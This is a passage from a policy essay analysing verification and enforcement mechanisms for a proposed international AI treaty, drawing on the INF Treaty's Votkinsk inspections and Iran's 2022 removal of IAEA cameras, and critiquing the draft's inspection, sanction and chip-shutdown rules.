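The American secretary of state protested to the Soviet foreign minister, and experts from both countries spent five days at the site. They changed some procedures without reducing what the machine could do under the memorandum, and by the end of March it was scanning missiles. According to Lifflander, the United States classed the episode as an "ambiguity", not a violation. He also rejects a claim by two American newspaper columnists that Soviet guards had drawn pistols on the technicians, writing that the guards carried rifles and never pointed them at anyone.

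A list of forbidden acts would not have settled this dispute, because the two sides disagreed about whether the right to scan had begun. An AI agreement should therefore specify a test for whether a new network tap is ready, and a substitute to use until the tap passes. The open canister worked well because the negotiators had already written it into the protocol.

### The cameras Iran no longer wanted

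Iran's 2015 nuclear deal limited its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions, and required more monitoring than its binding safeguards agreement with the IAEA did. The United States left the deal in 2018. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the extra measures, but let the IAEA's cameras keep recording. The data would stay under seal in Iran, for the agency to examine if the deal was revived.

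On 8 June 2022, the IAEA's board censured Iran for failing to explain nuclear material at three undeclared sites (Gambrell, 2022, *Iran Pulls U.N. Nuke Cameras in Possible "Fatal Blow" to Deal*). In a letter dated the same day, Iran said it would have equipment removed that went "beyond Iran's CSA commitments", meaning its commitments under its binding comprehensive safeguards agreement, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022). Over the next three days, at Iran's request, the agency's inspectors took down 27 cameras, an enrichment monitor at Natanz and a flow meter at a heavy water plant. The removal did not include about 40 cameras covered by the binding agreement, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*.

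The Arms Control Association says Iran removed the equipment in retaliation for the censure, and the timing supports this. Iran's legal argument still had some merit, because the legal basis for the equipment was a deal that the United States had abandoned.

The IAEA said it might still be able to check Iran's declarations if the gap in monitoring lasted no more than three to four weeks. In September, after more than twelve weeks, it reported that it would need all of Iran's records, extra inspections and the sealed recordings. Even then, it expected "considerable challenges" in confirming how many centrifuges and how much heavy water Iran had. The centrifuges matter most, because a state could use uncounted ones to enrich uranium at a secret site.

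Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of United Nations sanctions on Iran in September 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium probably mattered more than the missing cameras, both in the three countries' decision and in the Israeli and American attacks that June. Nobody can separate the causes neatly, but the gap in monitoring made it harder for anyone, including Iran, to show how large Iran's nuclear programme was.

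Iran's act was plainly deliberate, and it impeded verification. Neither point would be hard to prove in a case like this. It would be harder to prove that Iran had a duty to keep the equipment in place, since it had treated the equipment as voluntary. The binding text of an AI agreement should therefore cover the sensors the agreement depends on from the start.

### From a question to an inspection

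The mildest response is a query. Under Article XI of the MIRI draft, A notifies B and informs the Executive Council and the head of the Technical Body. B must acknowledge this within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Scher and colleagues set the five-day limit at half the Chemical Weapons Convention's ten days, and say that even five may be too long.

The next step is consultation, in which the council can have the Technical Body collect documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution. The draft sets no deadline for consultation, although the experts at Votkinsk needed only five days on site.

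The draft should add a separate step for substitute evidence. For each instrument, the parties should agree beforehand what B must provide if the instrument fails. If a network tap stops working, for instance, B could hand over the power readings for the racks it covered and let inspectors re-run a sample of the recorded work. This would not recover all the missing information, but it could show whether a more intrusive measure was worthwhile.

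If doubts remain, A can request a challenge inspection under Article X. It may also skip the earlier steps and request one immediately. B must grant access within 24 hours of the council's decision, and in the meantime officials from a party may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. A and B would choose the inspectors from lists that the Technical Body keeps, and both must approve them.

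If A took each step in turn, B used all the time it had and the council decided instantly, inspectors would arrive after six days. By then, an undeclared site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could complete five runs of 10²⁴ FLOP. The inspectors would probably still find the chips, because an eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms and B would have to remove more than 160 tonnes of equipment. At a site with 1,000 chips, it would have to move only about 16 tonnes. If B is the United States or China, it sits on the council and would learn of the request before the 24 hours began, so it could start removing equipment while the council was still deliberating.

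The draft in the November 2025 paper requires consensus on the council, so the United States and China can each block an inspection of their own territory. The version published with *If Anyone Builds It* requires only a majority. A majority of a two-member council is both members, so the change would help only if the council were larger.

Scher and colleagues modelled their inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but did not copy its better rule for deciding whether an inspection goes ahead. Under that rule, an inspection proceeds unless three-quarters of the Convention's council vote against it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision. States that wanted to protect B would have to gather those votes quickly, without B's own vote.

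Both versions cap challenge inspections at 20 a year in each party's territory. The INF Treaty allowed the same number of short-notice inspections in each of its first three years, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviets, Adhering to INF Treaty, Make Surprise Tour of U.S. Base*. The cap stops A from harassing B with endless requests. But if any of 200 buildings might hold a hidden cluster, A can inspect only a tenth of them in a year. The council can raise the cap by consensus in the paper's version and by majority in the book's.

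Inspectors can visit suspect sites more easily when a visit does not imply an accusation. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that the IAEA investigates such sites much more often in countries with an Additional Protocol, where the political bar to doing so is much lower. Baker also finds no known major failure in the strongest verification system of each type, whereas weaker predecessors missed serious violations. That record would not include violations that nobody discovered.

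### Sanctions, strikes and false accusations

If the Executive Council finds a violation, Article XI lets it order extra monitoring, make the party give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions. The finding requires consensus, so the United States and China can each block a finding against themselves.

Article XII lets a party act without the council if it has "credible evidence" that another state is working towards superintelligence in violation of certain articles. The party may then sabotage computers, seize chips or attack a data centre, but except in emergencies it should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. Jamming a satellite would violate Article X, which is not one of the articles covered, so it would not by itself justify an attack. A would need evidence of the forbidden AI work that the jamming concealed.

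The attacker must publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The council then reviews whether the action was necessary and proportionate, and it can penalise misuse under Article XI. In principle, this protects states against false accusations. But the consensus rule applies here too, so if the United States bombed a data centre on poor evidence, it could block the council's verdict.

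Scher and colleagues cite the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998, which followed Iraq's obstruction of weapons inspectors, as a precedent for Protective Actions. But American investigators concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, so the obvious inference from its obstruction, that it was still hiding weapons, was largely wrong. Early penalties should therefore be easy to reverse. If B breaks the rules, the other parties could first suspend deliveries of new chips, which would limit B's capacity without destroying anything.

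### Switching off the chips without a verdict

The shutdown rule in Article VII, paragraph 3, avoids much of this difficulty, because the Technical Body has to find only that it can't verify the chips' use, not that B cheated. The five days allowed for a reply under Article XI also matter far less if the chips are idle during that time.

It is fair to put the burden of proof on B if B only has to restore monitoring, but not if B must also prove what its chips did not do during the gap, because an honest operator may be unable to. The chips should restart as soon as the instruments work again, while inspectors investigate the gap separately using job records and power readings.

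A rival could still abuse the rule. A's hackers could disable a sensor in B's data centre, or A's experts could find fault with every replacement. At the chip price used earlier, 100,000 idle H100s would cost B about $2.1 million a day, or $64 million over 30 days, while A would pay nothing. The agreement should leave the finding to inspectors who do not answer to A, set them a deadline for approving repairs, and make any party that causes a false shutdown pay for it. Instruments should also record attempts to tamper with them, although a skilled intruder might make an attack look like an ordinary fault.

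The rule may be too weak against the United States or China, since either could veto the finding. Neither could veto the shutdown in the maintenance clause proposed earlier, because it would happen automatically.

### Alarms instead of accusers

Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that unusual computing activity should automatically trigger an inspection. They note that states have tended not to request formal challenge inspections when the suspect was protected by a great power. With an automatic trigger, a weak country does not have to accuse a strong one, and nobody has to reveal secret intelligence to justify the inspection. They leave open how sensitive the triggers should be.

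Too much sensitivity would produce a flood of false alarms. Suppose inspectors monitor 500 halls, and on any day each has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm:

500 × 365 × 0.001 ≈ 180 false alarms a year

If there is one real violation that year, and the system has a 90% chance of detecting it, at least 99% of the alarms will be false. Inspectors who find nothing 180 times may stop looking carefully. B could also set off alarms on purpose to keep inspectors busy elsewhere.

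Requiring a second instrument to agree would reduce false alarms. If the second instrument gave a false reading in only 1% of the cases where the first did, about two false alarms a year would remain. This reduction would largely disappear if both instruments shared a fault. The requirement would also lower the chance of detecting the real violation, from 90% to 81% if the second instrument were as sensitive as the first.

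The response can also depend on the number of alarms. After one alarm, the treaty could require B to supply substitute evidence within an hour or switch off the affected racks. After two independent alarms, it could allow an inspection without a vote. These inspections should not count towards the annual cap of 20, because B could otherwise use up the cap with false alarms and then start training.
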